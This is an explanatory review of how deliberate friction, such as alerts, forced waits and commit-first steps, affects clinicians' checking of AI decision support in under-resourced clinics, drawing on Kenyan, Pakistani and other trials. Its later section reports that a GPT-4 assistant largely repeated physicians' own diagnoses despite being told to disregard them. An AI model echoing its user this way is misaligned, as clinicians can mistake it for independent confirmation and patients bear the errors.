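# Friction versus efficiency in human-in-the-loop AI systems in under-resourced care settings

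## What counts as friction in an AI system that staff supervise?

Many of the AI tools that health workers use read a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis or warn of a possible mistake, then leave the decision to a nurse or doctor. Designers often add friction to this process, meaning extra steps such as a warning that the worker has to close or a box where the worker has to write a plan before any advice appears. These steps can catch errors by both the software and the worker, but they take time, which clinics with few staff have little of.

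At a primary care clinic in Nairobi, a clinician prescribed an antibiotic that the patient did not need, then removed it from the prescription after a red warning appeared on the screen. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate AI Consult, a tool that the clinic network Penda Health runs inside its electronic medical record. Each time a clinician finishes a key part of the notes, the record system sends them to a large language model, which returns a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians may ignore the yellow bell, but they must open and acknowledge the red pop-up before they can continue. They can then change the plan or leave it as it was.

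A yellow alert can matter too. In NPR's 2026 news report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri is a clinical officer, a health worker who in Kenya has three years of training and a one-year internship. She thought the boy had a cold. A yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She didn't have to act on it, but she listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. People presumably tell this story and the previous one because both end well. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time.

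### Terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives health workers advice or warnings about a particular patient. Health systems have used it in some form since the 1970s, mostly with fixed rules. A language model can comment on almost anything in the notes. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a clinician had recorded bacterial tonsillitis, while a blood test in the same notes showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed to the result, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. (OpenAI makes the model and paid for Penda's study.)

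In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews the AI's output and makes or approves the final decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this role the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. This bias gets worse under time pressure and heavy workloads.

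An override is a decision to continue without following a warning or recommendation, and it is sometimes correct. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, tested a tool called AIFYA in newborn units in rural western Kenya. Specialist doctors judged 12 of 118 sampled recommendations incorrect, so a nurse would have been right to override any of those 12.

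Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because they receive too many, or too many useless ones. A systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. That range does not measure fatigue directly, since many alerts in such systems have little clinical relevance and clinicians are right to override them. During a single shift, a tired worker can agree with the software too little because of alert fatigue and too much because of automation bias.

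### Deliberate friction

Deliberate friction is effort or delay that designers build into a system so that the user thinks or checks before acting. The table sorts it by what the user has to do. A confirmation step is any point where the user must acknowledge or approve something before continuing, so several rows are confirmation steps of different strengths.

| Kind | What the worker has to do | Error it aims at | What it uses up |
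|---|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | Wait a set time before acting | Hasty acceptance of advice, or a hasty order | Seconds in every visit, including those where nothing is wrong |
| Acknowledgement | Open or close a warning | A warning that nobody noticed | A few seconds, and some of the attention left for the next warning |
| Request to see advice | Ask for the AI's view | A mistake that the worker already half suspects | The effort of asking, and the time to read the answer |
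| Commit-first step | Record their own judgement before seeing the AI's | Automation bias | Time to write a judgement, then time to compare the two |
| Written justification | Give a reason for going against a warning | An override without any thought behind it | Typing time |
| Second person's approval | Get a colleague to agree | A mistake that the worker lacks the knowledge to see | Two people's time |
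| Hard stop | Change the order or get outside approval | An order that is almost always dangerous | The worker's discretion, and the patient's time when the software is wrong |

A forced wait is the simplest kind of friction to build. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, describe "positive friction" as small, intentional slowdowns that interrupt automatic responses and encourage more effortful reasoning. But a health worker can sit through the wait without reasoning.

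The friction that acknowledgements add depends mostly on how many there are. AI Consult requires them only for red alerts. AIFYA requires staff to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation before they can proceed, and it logs the choice. The log is useful to a supervisor, but a click on "acknowledge" is weak evidence that anybody read the text.

In the first version of Penda's AI Consult, from 2024, clinicians who wanted a second opinion pressed a button in the record and chose the type of feedback. This spares clinicians unwanted interruptions, but one who is both sure and wrong never presses the button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that staff used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months. Some skipped it when a case looked familiar. The researchers advised developers to consider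 designs that do not depend on clinicians asking.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) used a clear commit-first sequence. Community health extension workers wrote a care plan unaided, then revised it after feedback from a language model, so that the researchers could compare the two drafts. No patient's care depended on either draft, because physicians on site examined every patient afterwards and decided the treatment. In ordinary work, the extra writing would take time from the visit. The current AI Consult partly follows this sequence with little extra work, since clinicians have to enter a diagnosis anyway and the model comments on it only once they have left that box, though its comments on earlier boxes may already have influenced them.

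Requiring a written justification adds friction when a worker wants to override the software. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a scoping review, covers systems that let physicians proceed with a spinal scan that triggered an alert only if they gave a reason. Having to give a reason may make a physician reconsider, and it leaves a record for colleagues to read later, though a physician in a hurry can type a full stop instead of a reason.

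Unlike a pause, approval from a second person adds knowledge. A pharmacist may know about an interaction that the prescriber has never heard of. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, lists a call to a pharmacist or medical specialist as an example of an action that can lift a hard stop. If nobody answers the call, the patient waits. The systematic review of prescribing alerts mentions one near hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

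Researchers use the terms "passive alert", "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently, which causes confusion. For example, clinicians must acknowledge AI Consult's red pop-up but may then disregard it. This pop-up is a passive alert by the definitions in the spinal review and a soft stop by those in the health technology review. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study of prescribing rules in the United States, uses "hard stop" for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would make the same pop-up a hard stop. A finding that "hard stops work" is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing what the users had to do.

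### Friction nobody intended

Incidental friction is effort or delay that designers did not intend, such as slow responses, lost connections and typing the same data twice. Clinicians at Penda told Obong’o and colleagues that AI Consult was easy to use until the network dropped or the system hung. Paperwork also causes friction. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, point out that many clinics in poorer countries still rely on paper or on digital tools that do not connect, and that facilities in five such countries had to keep numerous registers and fill in recurring report forms. A new tool with its own data entry adds to this work.

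Some incidental friction comes from small design choices. In an early version of the current AI Consult, the screen showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick to stop this. AIFYA's developers planned for lost connections from the start, so the tablet stores each record and synchronises it later. Staff ran 35% of their sessions entirely offline.

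Users can misread the cause of a delay. Tan and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot and imposed a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. Participants often took the longer waits as a sign that the AI was deliberating, while some became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability. These were online volunteers doing office work, so the finding may not carry over to a clinic, but clinic staff would probably also find delays ambiguous. Staff whose internet fails every week have good reason to think that a deliberate pause means the system has hung again.

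### What under-resourced means

The most basic shortage is of staff. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of AI Consult. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. In Kenya, clinical officers like Njeri deliver much of the primary care instead, and they often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to ask.

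Visits are short as a result. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. Brey and colleagues write that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients in a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves less than seven minutes each. A thirty-second check in every visit would take 35 minutes of the nurse's day, or about the time needed to see five patients.

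Tests and medicines run short too, which makes some of an AI system's advice unusable. Clinicians at Penda reported that AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, or tests that clinics at their level seldom do. Such advice takes as long to read as good advice, and the worker can only override it. Power and internet connections are another source of friction, and Obong’o and colleagues want organisations to check both before installing anything. They also note that Penda has much sturdier infrastructure than most Kenyan facilities. Its clinics have had electronic records since 2017 and have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so incidental friction elsewhere is likely to be worse than anything in Penda's data.

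Some care settings in rich countries have some of the same limits. An understaffed rural hospital may have a single clinician on duty at night, and care home staff often look after many residents with no doctor in the building. But blackouts and medicine shortages are much rarer there, and staff can usually reach a specialist by phone. A rule that requires a second person's approval causes delays in such a hospital, but it is unworkable in a clinic with one clinical officer and no one to call.

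When a senior colleague reviews the notes, someone else has a chance to catch a wrong prescription. A clinical officer working alone has only their own second look and whatever the software supplies. Mistakes at this stage matter a great deal. According to Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. The central problem is that the settings with the least expert backup may need checks most but can least spare the time for them. Crowding makes checks harder to fit in, and it also increases automation bias, which makes skipping them riskier.

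The time a check adds depends on what it replaces. Thirteen of the staff whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said that AI Consult had cut the time they spent seeking second opinions, and one said clinicians used to walk from room to room to find a colleague. In a clinic with no colleague nearby, the check doesn't replace that search, so all the time it takes is extra.

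## What goes wrong when staff accept or ignore AI advice without checking?

Checking AI advice is worth the time only if it changes decisions that would otherwise have been wrong. Staff can make the wrong decision by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Researchers who study automated aids in jobs such as air traffic control call these errors misuse and disuse, as does *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Automation bias leads to misuse, while alert fatigue and distrust lead to disuse.

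Most friction makes either accepting or rejecting harder, so it tends to trade one error for the other.

| | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker accepts it | The advice helps | Misuse |
| Worker rejects it | Disuse | The worker has caught an error |
| Effect of a step that makes accepting harder, such as having to justify agreement | More disuse | Less misuse |
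| Effect of a step that makes rejecting harder, such as having to justify an override | Less disuse | More misuse |

Staff who become more suspicious of all AI advice will reject more bad advice, but also more good advice. An extra step can reduce both errors, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, only if it helps staff tell the two apart rather than just adding effort. For example, it could have them recount a child's breaths before they agree or disagree with the AI.

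Some staff may be too suspicious of AI advice from the start. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises research suggesting that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect a machine to be perfect and hold each mistake against it. But suspicion is sometimes justified, since the same paper reports that an aid may be worse than no aid when its reliability is below roughly 70 to 75%.

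### Planted errors in Pakistan

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences deliberately gave doctors bad advice to measure how much it would reduce the accuracy of their diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. The 44 doctors, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, so they had reason to be wary.

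Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. The researchers randomly gave 22 doctors the unaltered recommendations and the other 22 a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, which appears in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. For each case, the doctors listed three leading diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing each doctor's group.

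Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. An early plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave two points for the best final diagnosis, but the entry posted during recruitment gave 18, against one point for each correct supporting finding. The overall score therefore depends heavily on whether a doctor reached the right final diagnosis and less on how well they reasoned.

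These averages probably understate how much a planted error affected a doctor who read it. If they cover all six cases, half of the flawed group's cases came with good advice. If the harm fell only on the other half, the unadjusted gap in those cases would be about 23 points instead of 12. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and doctors who didn't read the flawed advice could not have been misled by it.

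Every doctor in the trial used AI and had taken the course, so we can't tell from it whether doctors with a partly wrong assistant do worse than doctors with none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that training did not prevent the problem, but that we don't know whether it reduced it. The review also describes an experiment in which wrong advice hurt doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Getting a colleague's approval therefore has the same weakness if the person asking defers to the colleague.

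Vignettes leave out most of a clinic visit. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, and the doctor can't ask another question, listen to the chest again or see whether the patient looks ill. The Pakistani doctors had about 12.5 minutes per case, slightly longer than the median consultation in the Kenyan trial, but they could spend all of it reading and thinking, with no queue outside and no patient to harm. Some of these differences would make misuse more common in real life and others less common, and the overall effect isn't obvious. The problem extends beyond this trial, since most randomised evidence on diagnostic help from language models comes from static text, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

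*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence about copying from a trial in real clinics. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. The doctors were therefore probably not pasting in the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot altogether.

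### Good and bad advice in Kenya

The most detailed evidence from ordinary visits comes from Penda Health's clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits at 16 clinics between July and September 2024. The clinics were using the first, push-button version of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. A panel of Kenyan physicians compared the notes clinicians wrote before seeing the advice with their final notes. The panel credited the AI with a change only if the change matched something in the AI's output and departed from the clinician's first notes.

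| What the physicians found | Visits | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% of all visits |
| Harmful recommendation from the AI | 115 | 7.8% of all visits |
| Harmful recommendation reflected in the final notes, fully or partly | 67 | 58% of the 115 |
| Existing risk removed or reduced after the AI's advice | 118 | 22% of the 547 |
| No change to the notes that the physicians credited to the AI | 917 | 62% of all visits |

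In their abstract, Agweyu and colleagues describe all 118 risks as fully mitigated. Their detailed results give 67 that were fully mitigated and 51 partly. (That 67 and the 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes match by coincidence.)

The clinicians' own notes raised safety concerns almost five times as often as the AI gave harmful advice. Of the AI's 115 harmful recommendations, 78 raised minor concerns, and follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result. A Kenyan clinician would easily spot some of its errors, such as expanding "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". Others would be harder to spot, such as a warning about an oxygen reading of 95%, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

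Agweyu and colleagues use "asymmetric adoption" to mean that clinicians took up harmful advice at a much higher rate than helpful advice (58% against 22%). Clinicians still followed helpful advice in more visits (118) than harmful advice (67). The 22% slightly understates uptake of helpful advice because it seems to count every visit with a risky first note, including some where the AI gave no useful advice about the risk. Clinicians kept to a risky plan in 420 visits, and the AI had offered helpful guidance in 362 of them. Counting only visits with helpful guidance, clinicians followed it in 118 of 480, or about 25%.

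Inertia explains at least part of this gap better than a preference for bad advice does. After the study, the team re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had rated as major concerns. Most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" such an endorsement by doing nothing, but adopting a correction means changing the plan. Clinicians who tended to keep what they had written would therefore appear to accept much of the harmful advice and reject most of the helpful advice. The audit covered only the major cases, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of them, so nobody knows how much of the gap inertia explains.

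The Kenyan counts also show what would be lost if clinicians became more suspicious of all AI advice. Suppose an extra step made clinicians 10 percentage points less likely to act on any advice, good or bad. Across these visits, it would keep about 12 harmful recommendations out of the notes, but also about 48 helpful ones. A step that made clinicians 10 points more likely to accept advice would have the opposite effect. This estimate treats all harms as equal, which they are not, but when most advice is good, friction that lowers trust in all advice is a poor trade-off.

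### Would a pause have helped?

People usually argue for friction by claiming that human reviewers cannot reliably filter out bad advice, and good evidence supports this. Penda's clinicians kept 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%) out of their notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

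The argument also assumes that reviewers failed because they did not think hard enough, and that a pause would have made them think. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the Kenyan review tested a pause, so neither can support these assumptions. A pause also does not supply missing knowledge, and Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. Sánchez also reports that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results.

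The Pakistani trial is the more encouraging of the two for friction, because the researchers chose errors that the doctors should have had the knowledge to catch. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 doctors, found that those who saw a colour-coded accuracy rating scored 7.6 points higher. The rating gave them information as well as a reason to pause, so friction may not explain the whole gain.

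Omissions are harder to catch with a pause because there is nothing on the screen to question. In the Kenyan review, 37 of the AI's harmful outputs left out a diagnosis that the clinician needed to consider. Sánchez describes a small British eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's help. The lack of a prompt seems to have reassured them. A green tick in AI Consult could also reassure clinicians, who do not have to respond to it.

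Lack of effort may not explain disuse either. Sánchez describes an American trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had prompted the model badly, or had fixed on a first impression and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test either explanation. Requiring clinicians to look at the advice does not guarantee that they will use it well. In the later Kenyan trial, clinicians had to open each red alert, yet Agweyu and colleagues report that expert reviewers judged 71.6% of clinicians' decisions unjustified in a sample of 1,000.

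### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Better models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients but makes each check less useful. If the AI is wrong in one visit in ten, a worker who checks every visit will encounter an error about once every ten checks. If it is wrong in one visit in a hundred, the worker will do about a hundred checks for each error, and the other 99 will take time without changing anything.

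Staff are also more likely to miss AI errors when those errors are rare, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

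Suppose a clinician makes a thirty-second check in every visit and misses AI errors at those laboratory rates. If the AI makes errors in a tenth of visits, catching each one takes about 12 checks, or six minutes. If it makes errors in one visit in a hundred, catching each one takes about 143 checks, or 71 minutes, which is nearly twelve times as long. Most of that increase comes from errors being rarer, and the rest from the clinician's attention slipping. Patients are still better off with the more accurate AI, because the clinician misses about 0.3 errors per hundred visits instead of 1.6.

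The effect occurs among specialists doing their ordinary jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers secretly added cancer cases to the routine work of a practice of 14 radiologists. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms contained cancer. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than its radiologists did in a laboratory test where cancers were common. None of the radiologists reported noticing the added cases.

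People are more likely to become complacent when they monitor a highly reliable system, according to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images while a mock AI drew boxes around its guesses. As the AI became more accurate, people did better overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. The researchers concluded that, after many correct boxes, people had stopped looking carefully at what was inside them. The Pakistani doctors met planted errors in half their cases, so any who noticed one had reason to check the rest more carefully. In the Kenyan review, harmful advice came up about once in 13 visits, which gives clinicians far fewer reminders to check.

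Adding reviewers may not fix this. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when only a tenth of the images contained one. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate because they shared the same bias. A clinic that cannot spare a second clinician may therefore lose less than it seems, at least for errors that both clinicians would tend to miss.

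### Losing the skill to check

Anyone who checks an AI has to be able to do part of the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether that ability fades. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Because the software was on some days and off others, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

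The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the later period, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without the AI, and the rate fell at all four centres. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is not clearly different from the rate before they had it.

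The design leaves room for other explanations for the fall in detection, and the most awkward is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly be because those rates were high by chance and then returned to normal. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, turned up about as often as before. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the detection rate should, if anything, have risen.

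Sánchez treats the study as an early signal, which seems right because three months of data cannot show whether a loss of skill lasts. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established solution yet. The team suggests testing "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people reason for themselves before they rely on the machine. A commit-first step is one such technique, and would at least keep clinicians practising.

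Finding adenomas on a video is very different from deciding whether a feverish child needs an antibiotic, so the size of the Polish effect is a poor guide to what would happen in Kenya. But losing skill would matter more in a clinic with a poor connection, because staff there have to work unaided whenever the network drops, often with no warning and no colleague to ask. Working with AI might also train clinicians, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, and a clinical officer who has read the same correction twenty times may no longer need it.

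## Which delays and confirmation steps make clinicians check more carefully?

Medicine and aviation used deliberate friction long before AI tools. Pilots read checklists, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" or name a second possible diagnosis before they settle on the first. Researchers have since adapted these habits to AI tools, usually under the name "cognitive forcing". Few experiments have measured both how well these steps help people tell good advice from bad and how much time they take.

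### The nutrition experiment

Much of the later work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), which reports an online experiment with 199 people in the United States. For each photo of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. The researchers programmed a simulated AI to suggest a swap and to pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

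In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. The researchers compared these with three designs that added friction:

- a request to see advice, where participants had to click a button to get the suggestion;
- a commit-first step, where they answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise;
- a forced wait, where they watched a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

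| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Rating of how complex the system was (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

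Friction helped people when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Friction made no clear difference over all the questions, so it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, friction lowered the share of people who found the right ingredient from about 72% to about 67%. That estimate is rough because it comes from rounded figures, but it means that in every 100 questions, friction added about five correct answers when the AI was wrong and lost about four when it was right.

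The three friction designs did about equally well. That would be useful to a clinic, because pressing a button takes a second and the forced wait always takes 30. But each participant tried only two of the designs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. It also did not include time as an outcome.

People rated the friction designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Anyone who chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore reject the designs that help most when the AI is wrong.

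Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, friction raised the share of fully correct swaps on the wrong-advice questions from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by roughly 20 points. High scorers also liked and trusted the friction designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers had no clear preference. The researchers worried that friction might widen the gap between people who were already doing well and everyone else.

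### Waiting on its own

Tan and colleagues added artificial delays to a chatbot's replies that did not improve its answers. The length of the delay did not affect how people used the chatbot, such as how often they sent it a new request. But people who waited only two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer.

Adding a pause to make staff more sceptical of the AI could therefore make them trust it more. However, Tan and colleagues did not test whether people caught errors, and they cite earlier research in which well-framed delays reduced overreliance. The wording on the screen during the wait probably matters. "AI is processing" may encourage users to think the system is working hard, while "What do you think is wrong with this child?" gives them a diagnosis to think about.

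Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, separated the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group had a chatbot that coached them but would write text for them only once their draft contained a position and a claim to support it. A fourth group had the same coaching chatbot, but each person waited as long for text-writing to unlock as someone in the third group had, whatever they had written by then. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors.

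The people who had to write something first spent longer on the essay and less time on the passages than those with the ordinary chatbot, and total time did not differ clearly between any of the groups. Compared with the people who only waited, they judged the passages faster, spotted errors about as well, and were better at identifying the type of error. This suggests that a step can move effort earlier without adding to it, and that the thinking matters more than the delay. However, the researchers recruited the waiting group later than the others, so assignment to it was not random, which weakens the comparison. The passages were also a separate task, so the experiment does not show how well people would check advice about their own work.

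### Committing to a judgement first

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's gives the clinician something to compare the advice with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this step with 70 physicians in the United States, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to state where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. One group gave the AI the case and saw its diagnoses before writing their own. The other group first wrote their answers using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and those answers, and finally kept or revised their answers.

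The physicians who committed to their own answers first scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's view and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's view first did about 9% better (95% confidence interval 1% to 16%).

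This looks bad for commit-first steps, but the trial included little of the misleading AI advice they are meant to guard against. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so a physician who copied it would have done well. Still, when physicians committed first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's view, and rose in 52.

The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses, which Buçinca's scripted AI could not have done. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the physician's. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had already received them, against 3% where it had not, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them. A physician who sees their own diagnosis in the AI's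 list may mistake it for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by making the clinician write an answer first but sending the AI only the facts of the case. Tools that comment on the clinician's own plan, such as AI Consult, cannot do this because the model needs to see the plan.

Physicians who committed first took an average of 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI first took 631, a 57-second difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the commit-first group, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be due to chance. In the hour available, the commit-first group finished an average of 3.4 cases, and the AI-first group finished 4.0.

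For a nurse with 70 patients in a day, 57 seconds each would add up to more than an hour. The trial's cases were harder than most clinic visits, so the actual total is probably lower.

Time pressure might reverse the benefit of a commit-first step. Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi and colleagues (2026) on when to give people access to a language model. Early access helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could impair their thinking when they had enough. Someone with too little time to form a decent first answer has nothing useful to compare the advice with. If this holds for clinicians, a commit-first step would work worst in the most crowded clinics.

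Another approach is to leave out the AI's answer. Researchers in Milan asked 16 orthopaedic doctors to look for fractures in 18 spine X-rays each. The doctors recorded a diagnosis, and the software then showed them three similar X-rays from past patients whose diagnoses were known. Two of those diagnoses matched the doctor's and one contradicted it. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors changed their minds in only 16 of 288 decisions, 11 times for the better and 5 for the worse.

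That is one net correction for every 48 X-rays, and each X-ray came with three more to look at. The researchers did not report how long this extra reading took. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six trainees did, although the trainees rated the help as more useful than the specialists did.

### Pointing attention at likely errors

Other designs ask the user a question about the advice or mark the parts that deserve doubt. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI shows the user a plan for a piece of writing before the user reviews its draft. They randomly assigned 214 people to one of four versions. In one, people answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. In another, they considered how the result would change if a key step were different. The third combined both, and the fourth had no questions.

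Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not raise people's mental load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. People again rated the less effective exercise, the "what if" questions, as more helpful. A tool for health workers could ask something similar, such as "This advice assumes that the child is not allergic to penicillin. Is that right?" This gives the clinician something specific to check, which is more useful than a general request to think again. But the experiment did not involve patient care, where a mistake such as giving the wrong drug can do far more harm than a poor writing plan.

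Making clinicians doubt an AI without helping them judge whether it is wrong in the current case may make their decisions worse. In another experiment by the Milan group, 16 orthopaedic doctors read 18 spine X-rays and saw the AI's answer first. The software then showed them two similar past X-rays to which the AI had given the same answer, one correctly and one incorrectly. The doctors could see from this that the AI makes mistakes, but not whether it had made one this time. Accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. The doctors changed about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse. The more experienced doctors made a disproportionate number of these bad changes, yet rated the extra X-rays as more useful than their juniors did.

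Friction does not always feel like a burden, at least to specialists with time to read. Eleven radiologists in the Swiss canton of Ticino tried two mock-ups of an AI tool. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject, and the other gave three or four possible diagnoses with evidence for each. The radiologists rated the two as equally easy to use but thought the second would fit far better into their work. Some said the second was worth an extra minute of effort. They looked at still images with no real patients, and the researchers did not measure whether their diagnoses improved.

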